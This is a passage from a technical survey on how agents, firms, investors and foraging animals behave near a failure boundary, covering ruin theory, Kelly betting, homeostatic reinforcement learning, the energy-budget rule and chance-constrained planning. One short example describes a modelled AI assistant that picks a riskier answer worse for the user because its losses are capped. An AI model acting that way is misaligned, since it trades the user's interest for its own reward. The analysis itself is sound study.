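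The counterpart of the 2.25 is the value an agent loses when a gamble fails, divided by the value it gains when a gamble succeeds. Chen derives a formula for this ratio far from failure in growth settings, where the agent always gambles. Without a boundary, the agent in the growth example would be worth 5.1/(1 − 0.95) = 102. Let u(S) be the amount by which the boundary lowers this. The Bellman equation then gives

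u(S) = γ[p u(S + 24) + (1 − p) u(S − 30)]

where p is the probability of winning. Far from failure, u shrinks by a constant factor with each extra unit of stock. Let z be the factor for 24 units, the size of a win, and let r = 30/24 = 1.25 be the size of a loss relative to a win. A loss then multiplies u by z⁻ʳ, so z must satisfy

γ[pz + (1 − p)z⁻ʳ] = 1

The solution between 0 and 1 is z = 0.6. With γ = 1, this would be the equation for the adjustment coefficient in ruin theory, so Chen's factor is a discounted version of the actuaries' number. A failed gamble raises u by a factor of z⁻ʳ and a successful one lowers it by a factor of z, which gives

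ratio = (z⁻ʳ − 1)/(1 − z) = (1.89 − 1)/(1 − 0.6) ≈ 2.23

The value of failure changes only the overall scale of u, which cancels. Chen's formula matched the simulated ratios in 343 growth settings with a median error of 0.14 per cent.

The closeness of 2.23 to 2.25 is a product of the chosen numbers. Rearranging the equation for z gives

ratio = p/(1 − p) + (1 − γ)/[γ(1 − p)(1 − z)]

The first term is simply the odds of winning. In the growth example, it accounts for 1.86 of the 2.23, and discounting adds the remaining 0.38. Chen's figures for wins and losses of equal size follow the odds closely:

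| Probability of winning | Odds | Ratio with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 1.55 |
| 0.65 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 4.34 |

The relative size of losses enters only through z in the second term, so it has little effect when discounting is mild. This explains Chen's finding that unequal payoffs contribute much less to the ratio than the boundary does. The ratio can be below 1 for a gamble with a positive average, contrary to Chen's claim that it exceeds 1 for all such gambles, even if losses are smaller than wins. For example, a gamble that wins 20 with probability 0.4 and loses 10 with probability 0.6 gains 2 on average but has a ratio of 0.84.

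An agent with a high ratio can still take risks. Far from failure, the loss and the gain in value both shrink towards zero while their ratio stays at 2.23, and the agent gambles at every step.

### The energy-store agent hunts at the edge

The energy-store agent has a much higher ratio than Chen's agent and takes more risk. With γ = 0.9 and a death value of 0, it always hunts. At energy 1, dying loses it 27.1 units of value and an extra unit of energy adds 2.65, a ratio of about 10.2. It still hunts because nine hunts in ten succeed, so the change in energy lowers its value by only about 0.3 on average after discounting, while hunting gives 2 more reward than steady feeding.

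The boundary would change the agent's choice if steady feeding yielded 2.8 instead of 1. The agent would stop hunting at energy 1, even with no penalty for death, but would still hunt at energy 2, where one failure is not fatal.

Even a small effect changes the behaviour of an agent that can adjust its risk gradually. Milne and Robertson (1994), in *Firm Behaviour under the Threat of Liquidation*, model a firm that maximises expected discounted dividends and is liquidated, with a value of 0, when its cash runs out. Producing more raises the firm's average income up to a point, but also makes its income more uncertain. The firm would produce at that point if there were no threat of liquidation, but the threat makes it produce less. It cuts output most when it has the least cash, but never stops producing, so it always accepts some risk.

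Caution of this kind does not guarantee survival. In Radner and Shepp (1996), *Risk vs. Profit-Potential*, a firm chooses among operating strategies with different average profits and volatilities. It uses the strategy with the least volatility per unit of profit when its reserve is low, and moves to riskier strategies as the reserve grows. But it pays out any reserve above a certain level as dividends, so it eventually goes bankrupt with probability one.

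### Betting a fixed share of wealth

Investors usually risk a share of their wealth, so their gains and losses grow with it. In 1956, John Kelly worked out the share that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. This Kelly fraction maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. For an even-money bet that wins 55 per cent of the time, it is 10 per cent.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, added a failure level to this problem. An investor with wealth W₀ chooses a share f and keeps to it until time T. If wealth falls to a threshold L, the investor must stop and keeps only a smaller amount B. The investor still maximises the expected logarithm of final wealth, which is already a risk-averse objective, so the question is whether the threshold adds to that aversion.

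Suppose first that wealth changes continuously. Let m(f) be the growth rate of the logarithm of wealth, which is highest at the Kelly fraction. The expected logarithm of final wealth, measured from the threshold, is then

log(W₀/L) + m(f) × (expected time before stopping) − log(L/B) × P(stopping)

A larger share f makes the investor more likely to hit the threshold and shortens the expected time in play. Growth, m(f), peaks at the Kelly fraction, so reducing f slightly from there barely lowers growth but makes stopping less likely. Raising f above the Kelly fraction lowers growth and also makes stopping more likely and the expected time in play shorter. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove that the best share is strictly below the Kelly fraction whenever the investor can reach the threshold before T.

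When stopping is costly, the best share first falls as the time horizon lengthens, because the investor has more time to hit the threshold. Over very long horizons it rises again, though never back to the Kelly fraction, because the one-off cost of stopping becomes small compared with the growth at stake. For the bet with a Kelly fraction of 10 per cent, the best share approaches 6.8 per cent if the investor starts with 2.7 times the threshold, and 8.3 per cent if the investor starts with 7.4 times.

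The final approach is from below if L² > BW₀ and from above if L² < BW₀, regardless of the average return and volatility.

The proof assumes that the investor cannot change f over time and loses nothing by waiting. It therefore does not apply to the retiree, whose fixed spending drains wealth.

### When losses jump past the boundary

The result can reverse when wealth moves in jumps. Suppose an investor has 105, must stop if wealth falls to 100 or below, and then keeps 90. If wealth moved continuously, the investor would always stop at exactly 100 and lose 10 by stopping. But an investor who stakes 22 per cent on a single bet and loses it would have only 81.9 left. The stopping rule replaces this with 90, which protects the investor from part of the loss.

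Zhang and colleagues prove that the best share can exceed the Kelly fraction only if wealth can land below B. In their calculations, the best share exceeded the Kelly fraction only near the threshold and when stopping cost little.

Milne and Robertson had used the same distinction to explain why some economic models predict caution near bankruptcy and others predict gambling. In their own model, cash changes continuously and the firm is cautious. But if the firm's next profit or loss comes all at once and on average leaves its cash exactly at the liquidation threshold, more variable profits increase its possible gains without increasing its possible losses, because the firm is worth nothing however far below the threshold its cash falls. For the same reason, a firm close to liquidation may not want fire insurance, although a firm with more cash would.

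Their real-world example is the American savings and loan associations of the early 1980s. Many were insolvent but kept operating. They had strong incentives to make risky investments, because they would recover if the investments paid off, and the federal deposit insurance fund would bear the loss if not.

Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) prove in *Outside options and risk attitude* that a decision-maker always becomes less risk-averse when they gain a fallback, provided they can decide whether to use it after seeing the gamble's outcome. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought that limited liability drew people into ventures they would otherwise avoid. In the investor's case, the 90 acts as a fallback after a very large loss but as a penalty after a smaller one.

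Limited liability encourages large bets more than small ones. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) considers a risk-averse person who has some chance of ending up above the liability limit. If a bet loses money on average, this person will refuse a small enough version of it.

Continuous movement does not always make an agent cautious either. *Balancing Shareholder Value and Financial Stability under a Reduced-Form Liquidation Model* (2026) describes a firm in distress that may be forced into liquidation, at a rate that depends on its reserves, before it reaches a final bankruptcy level. The value function can then be convex in the distress region, whereas in many standard models it is concave throughout.

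### A wealth level for every gamble

Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart proposed in 2009 that an agent could avoid bankruptcy by comparing each gamble with its current wealth. They define the riskiness of a gamble g as the wealth Q at which accepting it leaves the expected logarithm of wealth unchanged:

E[log(1 + g/Q)] = 0

For an even chance of winning 120 or losing 100, the equation becomes (1 + 120/Q)(1 − 100/Q) = 1, which gives Q = 600. At this wealth, a win multiplies the agent's money by 1.2 and a loss by 5/6, so one of each leaves it unchanged. At a wealth of 300, the factors are 1.4 and 2/3, so one of each leaves the agent with 280.

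An agent that accepts gambles only when its wealth exceeds their riskiness avoids bankruptcy with probability one, whatever sequence of gambles it meets. It should therefore refuse a gamble with a riskiness of 600 if it has less than 600, even if the gamble gains 10 on average and can lose only 100 at a time. A single loss would not bankrupt an agent with 300, but if the agent kept accepting gambles on these terms, with stakes that shrank along with its wealth, its wealth could dwindle to nothing.

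*The Foster-Hart Measure of Riskiness for General Gambles* (2013) extends the rule to gambles with a continuous range of outcomes, for which the equation may have no solution. An example is a gamble whose outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between −100 and +200. The expected logarithm is positive even when wealth is barely above 100, because outcomes close to the maximum loss are unlikely. In such cases, the paper sets the riskiness equal to the maximum loss, here 100.

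The rule makes an agent cautious at low wealth, whatever the agent's preferences. But its guarantee assumes that refusing is free, so it does not cover the retiree either.

### What decides the direction

Five quantities largely determine whether an agent near failure is cautious or gambles:

| Quantity | Favours caution | Favours gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The safe action keeps the agent alive | The safe action leads to failure |
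| Death value | Very low, if the agent can avoid failure | Close to the value of living on, or very low if failure is only a matter of time |
| Size of the possible loss | Losses take the agent just to the boundary | Losses go far past the boundary, and the agent doesn't bear the excess |
| Access to a safe level | The agent is there, or can get there without gambling | Only a large win gets the agent there |
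| Horizon | The agent has much future reward to lose | Few steps remain |

These quantities interact, so no single row determines whether the agent is cautious or reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) gives an example that involves both the size of the loss and the horizon. An AI assistant answers a user's questions and tries to maximise the user's total satisfaction. The user leaves if the running total falls to zero, and any dissatisfaction beyond that point does not count against the assistant.

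A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and subtracts 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and subtracts 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. With a running total of 10 and one question left, the assistant can lose at most 10. This limit raises the averages to 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so the assistant gives the detailed answer, although the user would be better off with the moderate one.

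A longer horizon can reverse the choice. Suppose the running total is 30. With one question left, the detailed answer is still better for the assistant, 8 to 7. With four questions left, the moderate answer is slightly better, 28.6 to 28.2, because a detailed answer that goes wrong would now end the conversation and lose the remaining rewards, while a moderate answer that goes wrong would leave 10 units to continue with.

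Jarne Ornia and colleagues express this trade-off by splitting the value function into two parts. The immediate reward encourages risk because losses are capped at the current total, while the future reward encourages caution because the agent collects it only if it survives. The current total and the number of steps left determine which part dominates.

The role of a safe level is clearest when an agent can recover after falling below it. In *Explaining the paradoxical effects of poverty on risk taking*, de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2026) use such a level to explain why some studies link poverty to avoiding risk and others to taking it. They assume that people have basic needs that cannot be partly met. Someone just above the level needed to meet them has a lot to lose from a small setback and so avoids risk, while someone well below it gains little from an extra dollar and has reason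 to gamble on getting above it.

### Why a fixed CVaR level behaves differently

When an agent maximises CVaR, its designer sets its degree of caution in advance through α. In the examples above, an agent's caution changes with its position even though its objective stays the same.

For a single gamble with no boundary, the CVaR choice does not depend on wealth. The even chance of winning 120 or losing 100 has a positive CVaR only if α is above about 0.917. An agent with α = 0.9 therefore refuses even with a million, and an agent with α = 0.95 accepts even with only 100, when a loss would ruin it. Under Foster and Hart's rule, both agents would accept if their wealth were above 600 and refuse if it were below.

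If CVaR applies to the whole return, with a penalty for failure, the agent's choices depend on its position, but a low α can still stop it from gambling when gambling is its only chance of survival. In Chen's decline example, when the agent's stock is 16, the safe action is certain to cause failure and gives a return of −95,016. A gamble fails with probability 0.6, for a return of −95,050, and otherwise delays failure for at least one more step. For any α up to 0.6, CVaR counts only the failed gambles, so the agent chooses certain failure over the risk of a return 34 units lower.

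## Set points, starvation risk and the choices of hungry animals

An animal short of food faces much the same choice as the energy-store agent, and biologists have studied that choice in experiments. Two theories make opposite predictions about an animal on course to starve. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, hunger is a penalty that grows faster and faster as reserves fall, so the animal avoids risk however hungry it is. The energy-budget rule assumes that the animal maximises its chance of surviving the night, and predicts that it will gamble once its expected intake is too low to keep it alive.

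### Reward as a reduction in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2011), in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, set out to explain where an animal's rewards come from. They developed the theory further in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They assume that each internal variable, such as temperature or blood glucose, has an ideal level called its set point. The animal's drive measures how far its internal state H is from these set points:

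D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the current levels, stars mark the set points, and n and m are constants that determine the shape of the function. If a meal changes the internal state by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The same meal is therefore worth more to a hungry animal than to one that is nearly full, and eating past the set point brings a negative reward.

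With a single variable, the drive is the deviation from the set point raised to the power n/m. The 2014 paper requires n > m > 1, so the power is greater than one and each extra unit of deficit adds more drive than the one before. The 2011 paper prints the condition as m > n > 2, which would have the opposite effect and make a hungry animal seek risk.

A convex drive makes an animal avoid risk. For example, when n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the deviation, so an animal 10 units short of its set point has a drive of 100. A certain meal of 4 units lowers this to 36, for a reward of 64. An even chance of 8 units or nothing gives a reward of 96 or 0, which averages 48, so the animal prefers the certain meal. The difference of 16 between the certain and average rewards equals the variance of the gamble, and it would be the same if the animal were 100 units short. With other powers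 above one, the aversion grows or shrinks as the animal gets hungrier, but it never becomes a preference for risk.

Keramati and Gutkin also simulated an animal that could move between two compartments with the same average food supply but different levels of risk. It learned to prefer the less risky one. The animal started at its set point and stayed close to it, because the food on average just covered its energy use. The simulation therefore did not test an animal on course to starve.

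### Why maximising reward keeps the animal stable

The theory's main theorem is that an animal that maximises discounted reward also minimises its total discounted deviation from the set points. Let D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on be the drive at successive steps. Each reward is the difference between two neighbouring values, and collecting terms gives

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

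The animal cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the total reward is highest when the sum of later drives is lowest. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and only the first and last states matter. The animal would then be indifferent between staying at its set point and making a long detour away from it.

A referee of the 2014 paper objected that some detours are impossible. An animal whose body temperature rises from 37°C to 45°C dies and can't cool down. If the drive is the squared deviation from 37°C, the model gives a reward of −64 for the rise and +64 for the return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the total is only −6.4, because the model has no death state to stop the animal from returning.

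Keramati and Gutkin replied with a simulation of agents that know nothing at first and move one unit up or down on each trial. One agent that started 30 units from its set point never strayed more than 40 units from it in a million trials. It tended to turn back early because each step away from the set point brought a punishment. But among 100,000 such agents, the largest deviation was 61 units. If a deviation of 50 had been fatal, at least one agent would have died while learning.

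A modeller can add death as an absorbing state, but the theorem covers only paths that end at the set point. Suppose that an animal is 5 units short and starves if it is 10 units short. With the squared drive and γ = 0.9, the two objectives now disagree:

- **Maximising reward:** staying 5 units short forever gives a reward of 0, while starving at once gives 25 − 100 = −75 and nothing afterwards. The animal stays alive.
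- **Minimising deviation:** staying 5 units short costs 25 per step, or 250 in total, while starving costs 100 once if the count stops at death. The animal starves.

The objectives agree again only if the modeller counts the dead animal as 10 units short forever.

Other models in this tradition come closer to including death. In 1994, Hugues Bersini described an agent that is punished whenever its internal state leaves a set range. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that in the original theory an animal's internal state doesn't change unless it acts, so it could reach its set point once and then stop eating. In their version, the internal state keeps drifting, and they note that an extreme value could kill the agent. But their agent still minimises its total drive over an infinite future.

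### The energy-budget rule

In 1981, the biologist David Stephens modelled a small bird in winter, which cannot feed at night and needs a certain energy reserve at dusk to live until morning. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, go through the derivation. If the reserve at dusk has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the bird needs R, then

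P(starvation) = Φ((R − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose that the bird needs 10 units and can choose between a feeding place with low variance and one with high variance:

| Expected reserve | Risk of starving, σ = 2 | Risk of starving, σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16% | 37% |
| 8 | 84% | 63% |

A bird that expects 12 units will survive unless it is unlucky, so it should choose the low-variance place. A bird that expects 8 units will die unless it is lucky, so it should choose the high-variance place. An animal with a convex drive would choose low variance in both cases, unless the high-variance place offered more food on average.

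Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that the drive function matches curves of survival probability. But in Stephens's model, the chance of starving levels off near 100 per cent when reserves are far too low. A drive with that shape would stop getting steeper as hunger grew, which would give a very hungry animal a reason to gamble.

Critics soon pointed out that, under the rule, a bird should gamble only when it is more likely than not to die that night. Such situations must be rare or brief, because a bird with a 37 per cent chance of surviving each night has about a one in a thousand chance of surviving a week.

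But the model assumes the bird makes one choice and keeps to it all day. A bird that can change its mind has more reason to gamble. Suppose it needs 10 units of food and has time for two meals. One place always gives 4 units, and another gives 2 or 6 with equal probability. Two safe meals leave the bird 2 units short. If it commits to two gambles, it survives only by winning both, a 25 per cent chance. If it gambles first and switches to the safe place after a win, its chance of survival is 50 per cent.

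Kacelnik and Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, describe further models in which the best choice depends on how an animal can die. If the only danger is running out of energy while foraging, and the animal gains energy on average, it should always avoid risk. If it also needs a reserve for the night, it should gamble only near dusk and only when it is behind on building that reserve. An animal that can use spare energy to reproduce may also have reason to gamble when its reserves are high. In one such model, as reserves increase, the best policy changes from caution to gambling, then back to caution, then to gambling again.

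The energy-budget rule is therefore one of several policies that follow from maximising survival or reproduction. This makes the general theory hard to test, because a defender can attribute any failed prediction to the choice of model.

### Caraco's juncos

Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, tested the rule on four juncos, songbirds weighing about 19 grams each. In an aviary at 10°C with ten hours of light, a junco needed about 765 millet seeds a day. After feeding for 90 minutes, it still needed about 602. Caraco then removed the food for some hours and afterwards supplied seeds at a fixed rate, so that a bird could expect more than it needed, about enough or far too little.

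In each test, one dish always gave the same number of seeds. The other gave a smaller or larger number with equal probability, and its average matched the first dish. The bird visited each dish 12 times to learn what it offered and then chose freely 25 times. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one dish as a preference.

| Energy budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour | Expected seeds by dusk | Preferred constant dish | Preferred variable dish | No preference |
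|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 120 | 900 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Negative | 4 | 60 | 270 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The birds' preferences reversed almost exactly as the rule predicts. But only three birds took part at each energy budget, so the 20 tests on a negative budget are not independent. Caraco warned that an animal in a permanently poor environment might do better to cut its energy needs and keep avoiding risk.

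Kacelnik and Bateson found a flaw in Caraco's design. To keep the hourly supply of seeds fixed, Caraco made the birds wait longer after a large reward than after a small one. The waiting time at the variable dish therefore varied along with the number of seeds, and either could have affected the birds' choices.

The fixed supply also meant that a bird could not increase its intake by gambling. Even without a fixed supply, gambling would have been almost useless. A bird on a negative budget that always chose the variable dish, which gave either 0 or 8 seeds, would have collected about 270 seeds by dusk, with a standard deviation of about 33. It needed 602, which is about ten standard deviations above that average. One bird nevertheless chose the variable dish in all 25 trials of this test, perhaps following a rule of thumb that helps juncos in the wild.

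In 1990, Caraco and colleagues avoided the problem with waiting times by changing the temperature instead of the food supply. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between a dish with 4 seeds and a dish with an even chance of 1 or 7. The birds chose the variable dish 60 per cent of the time at 1°C, when they needed more energy, and 37 per cent of the time at 19°C.

Kacelnik and Bateson doubt that these birds knew the odds. A bird that always chose the constant dish when it had a choice would have visited the variable dish only 24 times in the whole experiment. It would have needed about 96 visits to estimate the odds to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Uncertainty about the odds generally weakens the case for gambling, so the theory's prediction for these birds is less clear than it looks.

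### Later tests and reviews

Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species, including bees, fish, birds and mammals. Nineteen changed the animals' energy budgets and varied the amount of food on offer. Fourteen of these found some shift towards risk in hungrier animals, but only eight found a complete reversal from avoiding risk to seeking it. They suspect that the shift is less common than these counts imply, because studies that find no effect are harder to publish.

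Common shrews and sticklebacks reversed their preferences as predicted. Bumblebees foraging on wild flowers sought risk after an experimenter removed sugar from their colony's stores, but had no preference after the experimenter added some. Honeybees had no preference in either case, and in one study rats avoided risk under every treatment.

Results could differ even within one species. In eight experiments, researchers kept pigeons at 80 or 85 per cent of their normal weight and varied the amount of food. The pigeons avoided risk in two experiments, sought it in three and were indifferent in three.

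Body size may explain part of this variation. Among birds, the smaller species were more likely to change their preferences when their energy budgets changed. A small bird can starve in a single winter night, whereas a pigeon can live for a long time at 75 to 80 per cent of its normal weight. But all the studies that varied the waiting time for food, instead of the amount of food, used larger species, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of method.

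When the waiting time varied, animals almost always preferred the variable option, whatever their energy budget. The energy-budget rule doesn't explain this. Discounting may explain it, at least for a single choice, because a meal gains more value by coming five seconds early than it loses by coming five seconds late.

In a later review, *Triumphs and trials of the risk paradigm*, Kacelnik and El Mouden (2013) concluded that most studies do not support the predicted switch and that the proportion of failures has grown over time. They added that researchers should not have expected even the early experiments to support the rule, mainly because it assumes the animals knew all the probabilities.

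Lim and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that an animal's preference should be stronger when the choice has more effect on its chance of survival. Suppose an animal needs 10 units of food and can choose between a constant supply and a variable one with a standard deviation of 6. If both supplies average 12, choosing the variable one raises the risk of starving from zero to 37 per cent. If both average 20, it raises the risk to only 5 per cent. Natural selection would favour the correct choice only weakly in the second case, so an experiment on well-fed animals that finds no preference is weak evidence against the rule.

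This makes the rule harder to refute, because it allows any preference when little is at stake. It also fits Caraco's results poorly. His birds had their strongest preferences when their expected intake was hundreds of seeds above or below what they needed, so the choice hardly affected their survival. When their expected intake was close to their needs, they most often had no preference.

### Explanations that do not involve starvation

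Kacelnik and Bateson favour a memory-based explanation for at least part of the pattern. According to Weber's law, an animal's error in judging an amount grows in proportion to that amount, so it remembers one seed more precisely than seven. Suppose a junco compares one memory of each dish, and its errors have a standard deviation of a quarter of the true amount. A dish with 4 seeds will then seem better than one with either 1 or 7 in about 53 per cent of comparisons. For waiting times, where shorter is better, the same bias favours the variable option.

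This explains the two most common findings, that animals avoid variable amounts and prefer variable delays, without reference to survival. But Lim and colleagues point out that it cannot explain why some animals prefer variable amounts. They cite a 2000 reanalysis by Sharoni Shafir that combines the two approaches. In it, the energy budget determines whether an animal prefers the variable option, and Weber's law determines how strong the preference is.

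Another explanation is based on how animals learn. Food that arrives soon after a signal strengthens the animal's association between the two much more than food that arrives late. A signal followed by a mixture of short and long delays can therefore become more attractive than one followed by a constant delay with the same average. This explains the preference for variable delays, but in its basic form the explanation doesn't cover variable amounts of food.

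The evidence for homeostatic reinforcement learning comes mostly from other kinds of behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which rats were given a warning signal before daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the temperature drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the rats received the signal without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to counteract the cooling in advance, as the theory predicts. This supports the idea that animals learn to protect their set points, but it doesn't show how they would behave when every safe option leads to starvation.

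Neither the convex-drive theory nor the energy-budget rule fits all the evidence. A convex drive is consistent with the common finding that animals avoid variable amounts, and some convex drives would make this aversion weaker as an animal gets hungrier. But no convex drive can explain why hungry juncos and shrews preferred the variable option when the averages were equal. The energy-budget rule predicts that preference, but fewer than half of the relevant experiments in the 1996 review found the full reversal from aversion to preference. The evidence supports an effect of hunger on risk-taking in some small animals, but it is too weak to show that animals in general maximise their chance of survival.

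A better test would use a small species and let the gambles determine whether the animal meets its energy needs. The experimenter would also have to check that the animal knew what each option offered. For this, Kacelnik and Bateson suggest giving a bird more seeds than usual and watching whether it pauses after eating the number it has learned to expect.

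## Whether a plan still holds when it is reconsidered: survival constraints and chance constraints

The bird in Stephens's model chose a feeding place once and kept to it all day, but most agents can replan partway through. A plan is time consistent if it is still optimal, by the same criterion, at every later state it reaches, so an agent that replans has no reason to change it. Without time consistency, the agent may need precommitment to follow the original plan, meaning that it carries out the plan even where it would now choose differently.

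### Plans that never fail

The best plan under a strict survival constraint is time consistent. Suppose the plan reaches some state s with positive probability p and then fails with probability q. Its chance of failure from the start is at least p × q. The constraint requires this chance to be zero, so q must be zero, and the rest of the plan still satisfies the constraint at s.

The agent cannot find a better plan at s either. If another plan from s also never failed and had a higher expected return, the agent could have included it in the original plan from s onward. The combined plan would never fail and would have a higher expected return from the start, so the original plan could not have been the best.

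The permitted actions depend only on the current state, so the energy-store agent has to feed steadily at energy 1 whether it began there or fell there from energy 50.

Maximising the probability of survival is time consistent for a similar reason. An agent's chance of survival is the average of its chances from the states it may reach next, so a better plan for any of those states would also have been better from the start. The retiree who borrows heavily at wealth 5 is following the plan made at wealth 25, which already included that borrowing. Maximising expected return with a value assigned to death is also time consistent, as long as the agent discounts that value like any other reward.

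The difficulty arises when a designer sets the limit on the probability of failure above zero. The limit applies to an average over all possible outcomes, so a plan can satisfy it even if the probability of failure from some of the states it reaches exceeds the limit.

### The energy-store agent with a 2 per cent limit

Suppose the energy-store agent starts at energy 2 with γ = 0.9 and no penalty for death, and its owner allows at most a 2 per cent chance that it ever dies. Always hunting gives the highest expected return. By the gambler's ruin formula, its risk of death is (1/9)², or about 1.2 per cent, so it is the best plan within the limit.

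However, the agent has a one in nine chance of eventually falling to energy 1, where the same plan carries a risk of 11.1 per cent. If it then replans with a 2 per cent limit, it has to stop hunting there, because even one hunt carries a 10 per cent risk. An agent that always feeds steadily at energy 1 never dies, so it takes none of the small risk its owner allowed, and its expected return from energy 2 is 28.0 instead of 29.7.

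Replanning can also make the agent take too much risk if it can choose at random. For an agent that starts at energy 1 with a 2 per cent limit, the best plan is to hunt once with probability 0.2 and otherwise feed steadily forever. But if the agent feeds steadily for one step and then replans, it is still at energy 1 and has a new 2 per cent limit, so it again hunts with probability 0.2. It will eventually hunt, and it will do the same whenever it falls back to energy 1. Its chance of ever dying is therefore 11.1 per cent, the same as with no limit. The agent with a 5 per cent limit, described earlier, has the same problem if it makes a new random choice at every step.

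The owner can make the original plan consistent by changing the limit as the agent moves. An agent that starts at energy 2 cannot die without first reaching energy 1, which happens with probability 1/9. If its risk of dying from there is b, its risk from the start is b/9. A limit of 2 per cent therefore leaves a risk budget at energy 1 of

0.02 ÷ (1/9) = 0.18

Always hunting carries a risk of 11.1 per cent from energy 1, which is within this budget. With a limit of zero, the adjustment makes no difference, because zero divided by any positive probability is zero.

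### Haviv's example and the changed constraint

A fresh limit is stricter than the original plan in the energy-store example, but looser in an example from Haviv (1996), *On constrained Markov decision processes*. An agent starts at state x. With probability one half, it enters a part of the world where it has no choices. Otherwise it reaches state y and chooses between actions a and b. It stays forever wherever it ends up, and the expected share of time it spends in bad states must not exceed 0.125.

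| Where the agent ends up | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|
| The part with no choices | $0 | 0.2 |
| After action a | $10 | At most 0.05 |
| After action b | $20 | 0.1 |

From x, planning to choose b gives an expected share of (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15, which is too high, so the agent has to plan on a. An agent that started at y would choose b, which gives twice the return and has a share of only 0.1. When the agent that started at x reaches y, it knows that it has avoided the part with no choices, yet the bad states in that part are its only reason for turning down b.

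Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that the original plan is still optimal at y, but for a different constraint. If half of the runs have a share of 0.2, the other half can have at most 0.05 for the average to stay within 0.125. They describe the difference between 0.125 and 0.05, which is 0.075, as the part of the constraint that the agent used up getting from x to y.

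They prove a general version of this for plans that satisfy a Bellman equation with a multiplier on the constraint. The multiplier is the amount of reward the agent would give up to spend less time in bad states. It is the same at every state the plan reaches, and only the limit on time in bad states has to change.

### Squander or save

Chong and colleagues then describe a case that troubles their own reply. A lottery player wants to limit the chance of going broke before retirement to 30 per cent. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, work through it with a 10 per cent chance of winning and these numbers:

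| Lottery result | Choice | Enjoyment | Chance of going broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Squander | 50 | 100% |
| Win | Save | 30 | 5% |
| Lose | Squander | 20 | 40% |
| Lose | Save | 10 | 20% |

A player who loses has to save, because squandering would bring the overall risk to at least 36 per cent. But a player who wins can squander everything. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28 per cent, which is within the limit, and average enjoyment is 14, compared with 12 for saving in both cases. Chow and Pavone report that saving in both cases is optimal, but by their own numbers, squandering after a win is better.

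The adjusted limit for a winner is (0.3 − 0.9 × 0.2)/0.1 = 1.2, or 120 per cent, so a winner is effectively unconstrained. The limit is this high because winning was so unlikely that what a winner does has little effect on the average. Chong and colleagues take this as a sign that the form of the constraint is flawed.

The energy-store agent's limit can vanish in the same way. From energy 3, the chance of ever reaching energy 1 is 1/81, so a 2 per cent limit on the chance of death becomes a budget of 162 per cent at energy 1. An agent that started at energy 3 could deliberately kill itself on reaching energy 1 without breaking the limit, even though its owner would most want the limit to protect it when it is close to death.

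Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022) found milder behaviour of this kind in a simulated dam, described in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*. A manager sold hydroelectric power for 12 periods, and the dam had to be at least half full at the end with 90 per cent probability. In some runs where the water was low, the manager's best plan was to give up on the target and run as much water as possible through the turbines.

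Haviv proposed applying the limit to each run, with probability one, instead of to the average. This constraint is time consistent for the same reason a survival constraint is, and it would stop the lottery winner from squandering. But no plan can satisfy it in Haviv's example, because half of all runs end in the part with a share of 0.2.

Chong and colleagues would instead limit only what the agent can control. They would drop the limit for the part with no choices and apply it separately to the results of a and b. The agent then plans on b from the start and still chooses it at y, but the overall share of time in bad states is 0.15. A regulator who set the limit to control total harm would not accept this solution, because harm in the part with no choices also counts toward the total.

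### Carrying the risk budget

A designer who wants to keep the original limit can make the risk budget part of the agent's state. Chow and Pavone (2013), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, derive a Bellman equation for this. Adapted to discounted rewards and a limit r on the probability of death, it reads

V(s, r) = max E[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(S′, r′(S′))], subject to E[r′(S′)] ≤ r

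The agent chooses an action and also a budget r′ for each state it might reach next. These budgets must average no more than the current budget, and death requires a budget of 1. For example, with a budget of 2 per cent at energy 2, the agent can hunt and assign 18 per cent to energy 1 and 0.2 per cent to energy 3, because 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 0.2 is just under 2.

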